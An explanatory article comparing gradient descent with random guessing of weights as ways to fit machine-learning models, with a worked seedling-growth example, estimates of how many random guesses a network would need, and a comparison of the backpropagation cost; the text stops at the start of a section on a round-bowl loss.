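# Gradient descent and random search as ways of fitting model parameters

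## Two ways to set a model's parameters

Gradient descent and random search are two ways to choose the parameters of a machine-learning model. A model is a function that takes an input, such as an image or text, and computes an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine which output it computes, and N is the number of parameters. A straight line has two parameters, while neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems, have from a few thousand to more than a trillion. Training a model means finding parameter values that make its outputs match a set of examples.

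Almost everyone sets a model's parameters by gradient descent. They start from some setting, work out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, make all those changes at once, and repeat. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says that almost all training in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, relies on small variants of this procedure. The crudest alternative is to draw complete settings at random until one works. Nobody trains a large model that way, but researchers use random drawing as a baseline to find out how much the gradient contributes. In some well-known arguments about AI, people describe training as if it were a random draw or a brute-force search.

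### A model with two parameters

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling on the day of planting and again after one and two weeks, and gets 1, 3 and 5 centimetres. The model is a straight line:

height = w × weeks + b

The parameter w is the growth per week and b is the height at planting. The three measurements are the training data, the examples that the fitting procedure may use. The gardener also has a fourth measurement, 7 centimetres at week three, and sets it aside as test data. A model generalises if it does well on data it was not fitted to, and test data are used to measure this. Larger projects often also hold back validation data for checks during training. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) explains that the steps of gradient descent use only the training data.

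Both methods need a loss, a number that measures how badly a given setting does. A common choice is the average squared error, which for these three measurements is

L(w, b) = ⅓ [(b − 1)² + (w + b − 3)² + (2w + b − 5)²]

The loss is zero when w = 2 and b = 1. A reader can see this at a glance, and for a straight line a formula gives the answer directly. Neural networks generally have no such formula, so the example treats the answer as unknown and counts any loss below 0.1 as a fit.

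The first method is to guess both parameters at random between −5 and 5. The decimals of π, taken in pairs, provide random numbers that anyone can check. Dividing each pair by ten and subtracting five gives a parameter value, so 14 becomes −3.6 and 15 becomes −3.5. The first forty decimals give ten guesses.

| Guess | w | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6 | −3.5 | 122.92 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 10.52 |
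| 3 | −1.5 | 3.9 | 8.53 |
| 4 | 2.9 | −1.8 | 4.15 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 27.99 |
| 6 | −2.4 | −0.7 | 50.12 |
| 7 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 42.83 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| 9 | −2.2 | 3.4 | 15.00 |
| 10 | −3.1 | 2.1 | 33.34 |

None of the ten guesses fits, though the eighth comes fairly close. The ninth and tenth are bad again because the eighth doesn't affect later guesses.

Gradient descent starts from a single setting, here w = 0 and b = 0, where the loss is 11.67. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. At the starting point the line predicts a height of zero every week, so its errors (prediction minus measurement) are −1, −3 and −5. By calculus, the slope for b is twice the average error, which is −6. The slope for w is twice the average after each error is multiplied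 by its week number, which is ⅔ × (0 − 3 − 10) = −8.67. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the loss, and raising w lowers it faster. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size, which takes w to 0.87 and b to 0.60. It then computes the slopes again at the new point.

| Steps taken | w | b | Slope for w | Slope for b | Loss |
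|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −8.67 | −6.00 | 11.67 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.60 | −4.58 | −3.07 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.91 | −2.44 | −1.54 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.06 | −1.32 | −0.74 | 0.26 |

Three steps of gradient descent do better than ten random guesses, and a fourth brings the loss down to 0.087, low enough to count as a fit. For the held-back measurement of 7 centimetres, the best guess predicts 8.7 and the line after three steps predicts 5.8.

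With two parameters, random search is not much worse than gradient descent. About one in 260 settings within the allowed range has a loss below 0.1, so random search needs about 260 draws on average to find one, and a computer can make those almost instantly.

### The two procedures written out

Write θ for the whole list of N parameters and ∇L(θ) for the gradient at θ. Gradient descent is then:

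1. Choose a starting setting θ, usually at random, and a step size η (the learning rate).
2. Compute the gradient ∇L(θ) on the training data.
3. Replace θ by θ − η∇L(θ).
4. Go back to line 2, until the loss stops falling or the time runs out.

The seedling example used η = 0.1. The independent guessing procedure has come to be known as guess and check:

1. Choose a distribution to draw from, such as "every parameter uniform between −5 and 5".
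2. Draw a complete setting θ from it.
3. Compute the loss on the training data.
4. If θ fits, stop and keep it. If not, discard it and go back to line 2.

Each pass of gradient descent uses N slopes, one per parameter, to set the direction and relative size of every change. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together. Guess and check produces one score per pass and uses it only to decide whether to draw again, so a loss of 0.55 and a loss of 122.92 both lead to another draw.

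Gradient descent also builds on its earlier steps, because each step starts from the current point, while guess and check makes each guess independently of the previous ones. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) formalize guess and check as an infinite sequence of guesses drawn before anyone looks at the training data. The algorithm then chooses the first guess that fits the data, so the data affect only which guess is chosen, whereas in gradient descent they affect every step after the starting point.

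### Four procedures that share a name

"Random search" is an unlucky term, since writers attach it to several procedures with very different prospects.

Guess and check is one of the methods called random search. *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, uses "random search" for the loop above, which randomises the weights, tests the network and repeats until it finds a solution. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) later called it random weight guessing in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*. They used it to expose test problems that were too easy to be informative, and said they would never use it in realistic applications. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, credit the more recent name "guess and check" to *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues.

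Local random search, unlike guess and check, builds on earlier results. The *Mathematical Optimization Series*, an online course, describes a version that tries several random moves of fixed length from the current point and takes the best one if it lowers the loss. For example, if the seedling model starts at w = 0, b = 0, where the loss is 11.67, three random moves of length 0.5 might lead to (0.3, −0.4), (−0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3), where the losses are 11.54, 11.94 and 7.00. The search moves to the third point and draws new directions from there. The length of the moves can greatly affect how close the search gets to the minimum. In an example from *Random search*, a chapter of similar course notes, moves of length 1 leave the search stuck half a unit from the bottom of a simple bowl, because every point it can reach is higher than its current one. Moves of length 0.1 bring it close to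 the bottom. Both local random search and guess and check are zeroth-order methods, meaning that they use measured losses and no slopes.

Exhaustive enumeration tries every setting on a grid, without any randomness. This is "brute force" in the strict sense. At one decimal place, the seedling model has 100 possible values for each parameter and therefore 10,000 settings, which a computer can check easily. But each added parameter multiplies the count. Even a grid with three values per parameter has 3^N points for N parameters. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights can each take two values, giving 2^N settings. Their smallest network has N = 75,958, and they rule out direct counting as infeasible.

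The remaining use of the term, probably the most common among practitioners, is for choosing hyperparameters rather than fitting parameters. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of units in the network. The choice matters even in the seedling example, where with η = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first step overshoots and the loss rises from 11.67 to 22.4. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, recommended picking these settings at random rather than working through a grid, because usually only a few of them matter much for a given dataset. If only one of two settings matters, a grid of nine trials tests three distinct values of it, while nine random trials test nine. In their experiments, random search found models as good as the grid's or better in a small fraction of the computing time.

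That success does not carry over to guessing weights. Bergstra and Bengio's largest search covered 32 settings, far fewer than the number of parameters in even a small network, and each random trial was a complete run of an ordinary learning algorithm that fitted the parameters. Bengio also co-wrote the paper that dismissed weight guessing for realistic use.

### Chance inside gradient descent

Gradient descent also involves randomness, including in its starting point. In Google's *Linear regression*, a beginners' course page, the model starts with random values near zero. The starting point hardly matters when fitting a straight line, because the loss is shaped like a single bowl and, with a sensible step size, every start leads to the same bottom. A neural network's loss does not have this shape, and different starts generally lead to different final parameters.

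Gradient descent might still need a lucky start to succeed. Peleg and Hein's experiments allow a direct comparison, because gradient descent's starting points came from the same kind of distribution as the settings for guess and check. The networks had to tell apart two classes of small image, such as handwritten zeros and sevens, with only a handful of training images. Gradient descent reached zero training error from almost every draw, while guess and check had to discard many draws before one happened to classify every training image correctly. This shows that gradient descent can depend much less on the initial draw than guess and check does. However, the training sets were tiny and the networks had more parameters than they needed, so the result may not hold for harder problems.

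Calculating the gradient over a large training set takes a lot of computing time, so in practice each update averages the gradient over a small, randomly selected batch of examples, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In the seedling example, at w = 0 and b = 0, the week-zero measurement alone gives slopes of 0 for w and −2 for b. Week one gives −6 and −6, and week two gives −20 and −10. An update based on one randomly chosen measurement could therefore be short or long, but none of the three would lower either parameter. The average of the three is the full gradient, −8.67 for w and −6 for b.

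SGD computes each change to the parameters from a randomly chosen part of the data, so its randomness is noise in an estimate of the downhill direction. A random search instead picks the change at random and uses the data only to test it. Training can even work without random batches. Pakman and colleagues cite 2022 work by Geiping and colleagues in which gradient descent without them performed comparably with the help of an explicit penalty term.

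### Cost, growth and the choice among fits

Comparing the two methods requires knowing how much computation each one needs and how that amount grows with the number of parameters, N. The expected number of draws in guess and check is the inverse of the fit probability, the chance that one random setting fits the training data. The total computation for gradient descent is the number of steps times the computation needed for each gradient. Growth with N matters because a gap of 260 draws against four steps on a two-parameter line gives little indication of how the methods compare on a network with a billion weights.

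The two methods may also find different settings. Suppose the gardener had only the week-one measurement, 3 centimetres. Then every setting with w + b = 3 fits perfectly, and the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. These settings give different predictions for every other week. Guess and check, drawing from the same range as before, could find any of them in that range, so its prediction for week three could be anything from −1 to 13 centimetres. Gradient descent from w = 0, b = 0 always moves towards w = 1.5, b = 1.5, the perfect fit nearest its starting point, which predicts 6 centimetres. All these settings fit the training data equally well, so gradient descent reaches this one because of its procedure and starting point.

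Neural networks usually have enough parameters that countless settings fit the training data perfectly, but only some of those settings generalise. Pakman and colleagues, for example, trained networks with at least 75,958 weights on at most 600 images. Researchers disagree about why training so regularly finds settings that generalise. Chiang and colleagues argue that good generalisation does not depend on any special bias of gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein find that it does, at least as networks grow wider.

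## How many random guesses it takes

The cost of guess and check depends on one number, the fit probability p. Suppose the procedure needs E guesses on average. It always makes at least one. With probability p that guess fits and the work is over. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the procedure is back where it started, with E more guesses to expect. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

For the seedling model, p is about 1/260, so a run takes about 260 guesses on average. Individual runs vary widely. The chance that k guesses in a row all fail is (1 − p)^k, so half of all runs finish within 180 guesses, but 37% take more than 260 and 1% take more than about 1,200.

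Besides the model, p depends on the loss threshold, the range from which the parameters are drawn, and the training data. In the seedling example, accepting any loss below 0.2 instead of 0.1 doubles p, and drawing both parameters from −10 to 10 instead of −5 to 5 cuts it to a quarter. The training data matter because each additional measurement is another point the line has to fit.

### One factor for every parameter

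The quickest way to estimate p for a larger model is to treat the parameters one at a time. Suppose each must land within a fraction r of its range, whatever the others do. Independent draws then all succeed with probability

p = r^N

and the expected number of guesses is (1/r)^N. The seedling model fits this pattern with r = 0.062, because 0.062 × 0.062 is about 1/260. A ten-parameter model with the same tolerance would need about a trillion guesses. Even with a more generous r of 0.1, a model with 27 parameters would need 10^27, which is more than a machine making a billion guesses per second could have made since the Big Bang. For a billion parameters the expected number is a 1 followed by a billion zeros.

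This is the usual reason for thinking that random search is hopeless, and for large models the conclusion is right. But the estimate assumes that every parameter has to be near one particular value. A small change to the seedling model shows what happens when that is false. Write the growth rate as a sum of two parameters:

height = (u + v) × weeks + b

There are now three parameters, so the rule with r = 0.062 gives about 4,200 guesses, but the correct figure is 325. Only the sum u + v has to be near 2, and for 80% of the possible values of u, some v within range brings the sum to 2. The third parameter therefore multiplies the number of guesses by 1.25, rather than by 16 as the rule implies.

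A neural network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed activation function. The output is the sum of the hidden neurons' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. If two neurons swap places and take their weights with them, the sum stays the same, so the neurons in a layer of 100 can be put in any of 100! orders (about 10^158) without changing what the network computes.

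A network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 1,100 weights, so at r = 0.1 the rule gives 10^1,100 guesses. Dividing by the number of ways to order the hidden neurons still leaves about 10^942, which is too many to try. Neurons that don't affect the output reduce the number much more, because if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its ten incoming weights can have any values.

### Copying a smaller network

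Buzaglo and colleagues used idle neurons to prove a lower limit on the fit probability. They assume that a small network, the teacher, labelled all the data. They then calculate the probability that a larger network with random weights, the student, computes the same function. Such a student fits any training set labelled by the teacher.

In their simplest case both networks have d inputs, one hidden layer and one output whose sign is the label. The teacher has t hidden neurons and the student has s, a larger number. Every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and all Q values are equally likely. The student is sure to match the teacher if its weights meet these conditions:

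- Its first t neurons have the same incoming weights as the teacher's neurons. This settles d × t weights.
- Those t neurons also have the teacher's outgoing weights. This settles another t.
- All the remaining neurons have an outgoing weight of zero. This settles s − t.

That makes dt + s weights in total, each of which has the required value with probability 1/Q. The incoming weights of the idle neurons don't matter. The chance of matching the teacher is therefore at least

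Q^−(dt + s)

In this example, there are 10 inputs, the teacher has 2 hidden neurons, and Q = 16, so each weight takes 4 bits. The table compares the student's full size in bits with the number of bits that a random draw has to get right.

| Hidden neurons | Weights | Full size in bits | Weights that must match | Bits that must match | Chance of matching the teacher, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
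| 2 (same width as the teacher) | 22 | 88 | 22 | 88 | 1 in 3 × 10^26 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 4,400 | 120 | 480 | 1 in 3 × 10^144 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 44,000 | 1,020 | 4,080 | 1 in 2 × 10^1,228 |

A random guess has a 1 in 2^4,400 chance, or about 1 in 10^1,325, of matching one particular setting of the 100-neuron student. Idle neurons remove 3,920 of the 4,400 bits that a guess must match. Reordering removes only about 13 more, because the teacher's two neurons could be in any of 9,900 ordered pairs of positions.

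Each extra hidden neuron adds 44 bits to the student's size but multiplies the upper bound on the number of guesses by only 16, because only its 4-bit outgoing weight has to be zero. The bound still grows exponentially with width, but much more slowly than the parameter count suggests. Random guessing is impractical even when the student is exactly as wide as the teacher, since finding its 22 weights may take some 10^26 guesses.

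Deeper networks are harder to copy this way, because the weights from every idle neuron in one layer to each copied neuron in the next must be zero. The number of weights that must match then grows with the student's width times the teacher's. Buzaglo and colleagues avoid most of this increase by giving each neuron a scale factor, as some common normalisation methods do. Setting that factor to zero switches off the neuron, so the number of parameters that must match again grows only in proportion to the student's width.

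The proof assumes that the weights have a limited set of values that includes zero and that the labels contain no errors. The general theorem for deeper networks also requires an activation function that gives zero for an input of zero. The most important assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network had reached zero test error even on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so nobody knows how large a teacher for real data would have to be.

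The paper mainly studies whether guessed networks generalise, and its guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of guesses. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the guarantee would match the network's actual error rate of about 30% if there were a teacher network one-eighth as wide, with some 241,000 parameters. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and for that number the formula allows up to about 10^167,000 guesses. So a fit probability can be large enough for a useful theorem about generalisation but far too small for anyone to run the procedure.

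When weights are continuous, a randomly chosen weight has zero chance of exactly equalling the teacher's. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) therefore let each copied weight vary within a small interval. They use ReLU networks, in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. An extra neuron stays off if its connections from the copied neurons are weak and the constant added to its sum is strongly negative. Most other weights can then take any value in their range.

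The share of parameter space that such copies occupy is a product of small fractions, one for each restricted weight. This is the r^N rule with N counting only the restricted weights. Two layers of width 1,000 have a million connections between them, and copying a network of width 10 restricts about 10,000 of these. But the fractions can be very small, because a slight error in an early layer of a deep network may grow exponentially on its way to the output, so the copy may need very precise weights. Madhow and Wang state that a learner of this kind cannot feasibly be run.

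### More examples, more guesses

Guess and check only has to find parameters that fit the training examples, which is easier than matching a teacher on every possible input. With few examples, this can be easy. If each guess is a function that assigns one of two labels to every input by tossing a fair coin, it gets all n training labels right with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of guesses is 2^n. That is 65,536 for 16 examples and about 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, the expected number is 10^n. In slides on their experiments, Chiang and colleagues warn that the work can grow exponentially with the number of examples and the number of classes.

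A random network can be more or less likely to fit n training labels than a function that assigns labels by coin toss, which fits them with probability 2^−n. Peleg and Hein note that many random networks give nearly every input the same label. Such networks fail when the training set includes both classes, so for very small training sets the fit probability can fall below 2^−n. For larger training sets it can be higher. Peleg and Hein managed to run guess and check with 128 images of zeros and sevens. Coin-tossing would have needed about 3 × 10^38 guesses, so the true fit probability must have been many orders of magnitude higher than 2^−128.

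The same experiments directly test the r^N rule. Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, so that it had between 269 and 43,746 parameters. With r = 0.1, the rule predicts a fit probability of 10^−269 for the narrowest version and 10^−43,746 for the widest. The measured probability stayed about the same across all widths, both in LeNet and in two other kinds of network, so one can't infer the fit probability from the parameter count. Adding layers did lower it, in a comparison of networks with 198 to 4,753 parameters, and Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper random networks compute more complex functions. These tests used two classes and usually no more than 32 images, so they don't rule out that greater width lowers the fit probability for large training sets.

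For a given network, adding examples can only reduce the fit probability, because each one rules out some settings and never brings any back. But if the labels come from a function that the network can compute, the settings that compute that function fit every example, however many there are. The fit probability therefore can't fall below the chance of drawing one of these settings, and the expected number of guesses can't rise above the inverse of that chance.

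In the example with 100 hidden neurons, this limit is at most 2^480 guesses. A function that labels examples by tossing a coin would need 2^480 guesses to fit 480 examples and 2^10,000 to fit 10,000, while guess and check would still need no more than 2^480. The limit assumes that the labels are correct. If some are wrong, a network has to reproduce the errors as well as the pattern to fit the data, and in Madhow and Wang's analysis the logarithm of the limit rises roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels.

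### Benchmarks that guessing could solve

When the fit probability is high, it is easy to measure by drawing random networks and counting how many fit. Researchers have done this for tasks used to compare learning algorithms, and found that random guessing easily solved some of them.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry information from each step to the next. The benchmarks they used were supposed to measure how well an algorithm learns to use information from much earlier in a sequence. In the latch task, the network has to retain which kind of signal began the sequence. The two-sequence task is similar, with one or more informative elements at the start. In the parity task, the network has to determine whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. The Tomita grammars are small sets of rules that a sequence either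 follows or breaks.

Each guess drew every weight uniformly between −100 and 100, and guessing continued until a network classified 100 training sequences correctly. Most of the sequences were 500 to 600 elements long, often much longer than in the earlier work. The table gives the average number of guesses for the better of the two main network designs, next to results reported by other researchers.

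| Task | Random guesses | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, three free parameters | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Two-sequence, three informative elements | about 68,000 | 2,900 trials |
| Parity, clean input | 2,797 | about 3,400 trials, with 12% error |
| Parity, noisy input | 41,400 | about 3,400 trials, with 12% error |
| Tomita grammar 1 | 182 | 23,000–46,000 sequences |
| Tomita grammar 2 | 1,511 | 77,000–200,000 sequences |
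| Tomita grammar 4 | 13,833 | 46,000–210,000 sequences |

The columns aren't quite comparable. For the Tomita grammars, the earlier figures are numbers of training sequences, and checking one guess can take several sequences. Schmidhuber and colleagues also mention that gradient descent did reasonably well on these grammars with their network designs and very short training sequences. Still, random guessing learns nothing from its failures, so it should not come close to a serious learning algorithm, yet it was far ahead on several tasks.

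In the latch task, the weights were drawn from such a wide range that getting the signs of the three parameters right is almost enough, and there are only eight combinations of signs. One of the other designs had ten hidden neurons and, going by its description, about fifty weights. If each weight had needed the right sign, guessing would have taken around 10^15 tries. With this design, guessing solved clean parity in 2,797 tries, so most of the weights can't have mattered much. These tasks had been hard for gradient training because the error signal fades as it passes back through a long sequence, even though solutions were common.

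Guessing did much worse when the network had to recognise a pattern of three real numbers or when the input contained noise. Schmidhuber and colleagues recommended building such features into new benchmarks and trying random guessing on every benchmark first. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already called tasks trivial if random search solves them quickly. They then presented a harder task that their network design, the LSTM, could learn but random search could not solve quickly.

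About twenty years later, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions (*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, 2020). They used five control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection, and three network designs, and drew 10,000 random networks for each combination of task and design. Every network played 20 rounds. The table shows the best average score for each design and the score that counts as solving the task. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

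| Task | Solved at | No hidden layer | One hidden layer of 4 | Two hidden layers of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCarContinuous: rock a weak car up a hill | 90 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar: the same with three fixed actions | −110 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | −60 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 |
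| Pendulum: swing up a pendulum and hold it | −140 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 |

More than 3% of the networks without a hidden layer, which have eight weights, solved CartPole. By the 1/p rule, finding one that works takes at most about 33 guesses on average. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

The continuous car task is another case where more parameters made guessing easier. The best of 10,000 networks with two weights scored zero, while the best of those with 28 weights solved the task. Solutions were still rare, at fewer than one in a thousand. On the other three tasks no guess reached the threshold, and the pendulum scores were far below it. Random guessing therefore separated the easy benchmarks from the harder ones in under 20 hours on one machine. All of these networks were tiny, and Oller and colleagues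 write that the method appears to be limited for large networks, such as those that play video games from images.

### The odds of guessing a language model

No one can count successes for a trained language model, because there would never be any. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability from the shape of the region around one model. The model was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They put the chance of drawing a network that behaves like it at about

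1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

which is one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. The random draws in this calculation come from the distribution that supplied the model's starting weights before training.

Scherlis and Belrose count a copy as behaving like the trained model if the KL divergence between the two models' predictions averages at most 0.01 nats. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's, and is zero when they agree exactly. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Roughly, if the trained model's probabilities were correct, the copy would give the actual next token about 1% less probability on average. Scherlis and Belrose measured the divergence on 20 passages with 10,926 tokens in total.

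The method works outwards from the trained weights:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Find how far the weights can move in that direction before the divergence reaches 0.01 nats.
3. Repeat this for many directions.
4. Combine the distances into a volume, giving each region the weight that the starting distribution gives it.

The seedling model shows how to calculate a volume, in this case an area, from distances. The settings with a loss below 0.1 form an ellipse centered on w = 2, b = 1, with its edge between 0.20 and 0.60 from the center, depending on the direction. The squared distance to the edge, averaged over all directions, is 0.1225, and multiplying by π gives an area of 0.385. The square of possible settings has an area of 100, so the fit probability is 0.00385, or 1 in 260 as before.

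With N parameters, the calculation uses the Nth power of the distance instead of the square, which is why the estimate tends to be too low. In 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away counts for about 10^134,000 times as much, before the weighting in step 4. Nearly all the volume can therefore lie in rare directions that a sample of a few hundred or thousand will miss. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly. They find these directions from statistics that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, already collects during training. The correction raised the estimate, but they say it is still unclear how close it is to the true value.

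The chance that the method overstates the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, so a large overestimate is very unlikely. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower limit on the probability, but the actual value could be much higher.

The choice of 0.01 nats has a fairly small effect on the number of zeros in the expected number of guesses. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold, the volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power N/2, where N is the number of parameters. For 31 million parameters, a tenfold looser threshold multiplies the probability of success by about 10^15,500,000, which reduces the number of zeros from 360 million to about 344 million. Loosening the threshold to a full nat, a hundred times the original, reduces it to around 329 million.

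The estimate works out to about one chance in 400 billion per parameter if it is divided evenly among them. This is far lower than the r = 0.1 that seemed generous earlier, which would give only 31 million zeros for the whole model. The difference may be partly because training moved some weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces. The underestimation described above probably also contributes.

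The figure also covers only one neighbourhood. It leaves out settings that can't be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without passing through worse imitations. It also leaves out networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, but including them would make little difference, since ten layers of 1,000 neurons each would remove fewer than 26,000 of the 360 million zeros. A more serious problem is that it leaves out networks that predict text as well as Pythia but make different predictions. Guess and check would accept any of these, so its fit probability could be much higher than the chance of imitating this one model, and the method doesn't estimate how much higher.

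There is little reason to think that the difference would make guessing practical. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that random guesses close to the weights of a large trained model can be useful, but it still compares guessing from scratch to looking for a needle in a haystack. Scherlis and Belrose's measurements support this view. They found that the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M shrank during training, so the model became harder to hit by chance as it learned more.

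## What the gradient adds at each step

Each gradient descent step on the seedling model needed two slopes, and a step on a model with N parameters needs N. The most direct way to find a slope is to raise one parameter slightly, evaluate the loss again, and divide the change in loss by the change in the parameter. At w = 0 and b = 0, raising w to 0.1 lowers the seedling loss from 11.67 to 10.82, so the estimated slope is −8.5, close to the exact −8.67. Raising b to 0.1 instead gives an estimate of −5.9, close to the exact −6. Estimating both slopes takes three loss evaluations, including one at the starting point, and estimating N slopes takes N + 1.

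Measuring the slopes one by one takes far too many evaluations for a large model. If one evaluation of a billion-parameter model takes a second, a single step takes a billion and one seconds, or nearly 32 years. Backpropagation computes the same slopes in about five seconds, without the small errors that come from measuring them.

### All the slopes from one backward pass

A computer works out a loss through a long sequence of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. Backpropagation goes through the sequence forwards to get the loss and then backwards to get the slopes. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, illustrate the saving with a product of many numbers, and four numbers are enough to show how it works. The forward pass for 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 has three lines:

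1. 2 × 3 = 6
2. 6 × 4 = 24
3. 24 × 5 = 120

The backward pass starts from line 3. The result rises 24 times as fast as the 5 does, and 5 times as fast as the intermediate value 24 does. That 24 came from 6 × 4, so the slope for the 4 is 5 × 6 = 30, and the slope for the 6 is 5 × 4 = 20. The 6 came from 2 × 3, so the slope for the 3 is 20 × 2 = 40, and the slope for the 2 is 20 × 3 = 60.

Backpropagation saves work by reusing the slopes of the intermediate values. For example, it uses the slope of 20 for both numbers that went into the 6. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, computing all the slopes separately takes 998,000 multiplications, while the forward and backward passes together take 2,995. In a neural network, an early weight affects the loss through thousands of later values, and backpropagation computes the slope for each of those values only once.

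According to the cheap gradient principle, computing all N slopes takes at most a fixed multiple of the operations needed to compute the loss, however large N is. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe in 1982 and cites Andreas Griewank for the name. Baur and Strassen proved a version in 1983, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states with a factor of 5 for polynomials. Some accounts give their factor as 3, but Gasnikov and colleagues explain that this version counts only certain multiplications and divisions. In practice the factor is often about 4 to 5, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). A larger model still takes longer per gradient because computing the loss takes longer.

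A forward pass can also compute slopes, but it follows the effect of one chosen change at a time, so getting all N slopes takes about N times the work. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass (6 and 24 in the example), so the computer has to store them or compute them again. Gasnikov and colleagues call this memory use the bottleneck in training large networks.

Backpropagation also needs access to the operations that compute the loss, so it can't be used when the loss comes from a physical experiment or a closed simulation program. Operations with kinks, such as ReLU, are less of a problem, since *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bound on computation to programs that contain them.

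The gradient is unusual in that all N of its numbers can be computed in about the time it takes to compute one. Computing the curvatures, which show how the slopes change, takes much longer. A model with N parameters has N² curvatures, and by the standard bounds computing them all takes about N times as long as computing the gradient. A model with a billion parameters has 10^18 of them.

### A random direction is nearly sideways

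A search without gradients can pick a direction at random and move along it, forwards or backwards, by whatever distance lowers the loss most. How much the loss falls depends on the angle φ between this direction and the direction of steepest descent, which is opposite to the gradient.

The average value of cos² φ is 1/N. To see why, choose N perpendicular axes, with the first along the direction of steepest descent. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines of the angles between any direction and the N axes add up to 1. A random direction favours none of the axes, so each squared cosine averages 1/N. The square root of this average gives a typical cosine and angle:

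| N | Typical cosine | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84.3° |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 89.94° |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 89.998° |

In two dimensions, half of all random lines through a point lie within 45° of the line along the gradient. In 100 dimensions, about one in 7 × 10^15 does.

The improvement from a step follows from the angle. Let G be the length of the gradient, which is the slope in the steepest direction, and let c be the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes along the way. For simplicity, c is the same in every direction. Moving a distance t changes the loss by

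−t G cos φ + ½ c t²

The first term is the gain from going downhill, and the second is the loss from the ground curving upwards. The best distance is t = G cos φ / c, which lowers the loss by

G² cos² φ / (2c)

A step straight downhill has cos φ = 1 and gains G²/(2c). A random direction gains G²/(2cN) on average, which is N times less.

Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2011), in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit*, prove that the guaranteed gain is smaller by the same factor for every convex loss whose curvature never exceeds c. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which rules out separate valleys. Their lemmas also show that the sideways parts of random steps average out, leaving a downhill movement N times shorter than a gradient step. It therefore takes roughly N random steps to match one gradient step.

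Testing many directions before each move helps little when a model has many parameters. The examples in *Random search* test 1,000 directions per step, which works well with two parameters. With millions of parameters, the best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 3.2/√N, so it gains about ten times as much as a single random direction, for 1,000 times the work. Taking 1,000 steps in succession, with one random direction tested for each, gains more for the same work.

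### One bowl, several methods

The simplest loss on which to compare the methods is a perfectly round bowl,

f(x) = ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the minimum. Let N = 100, start at distance 1, and aim for distance 0.1, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.005.

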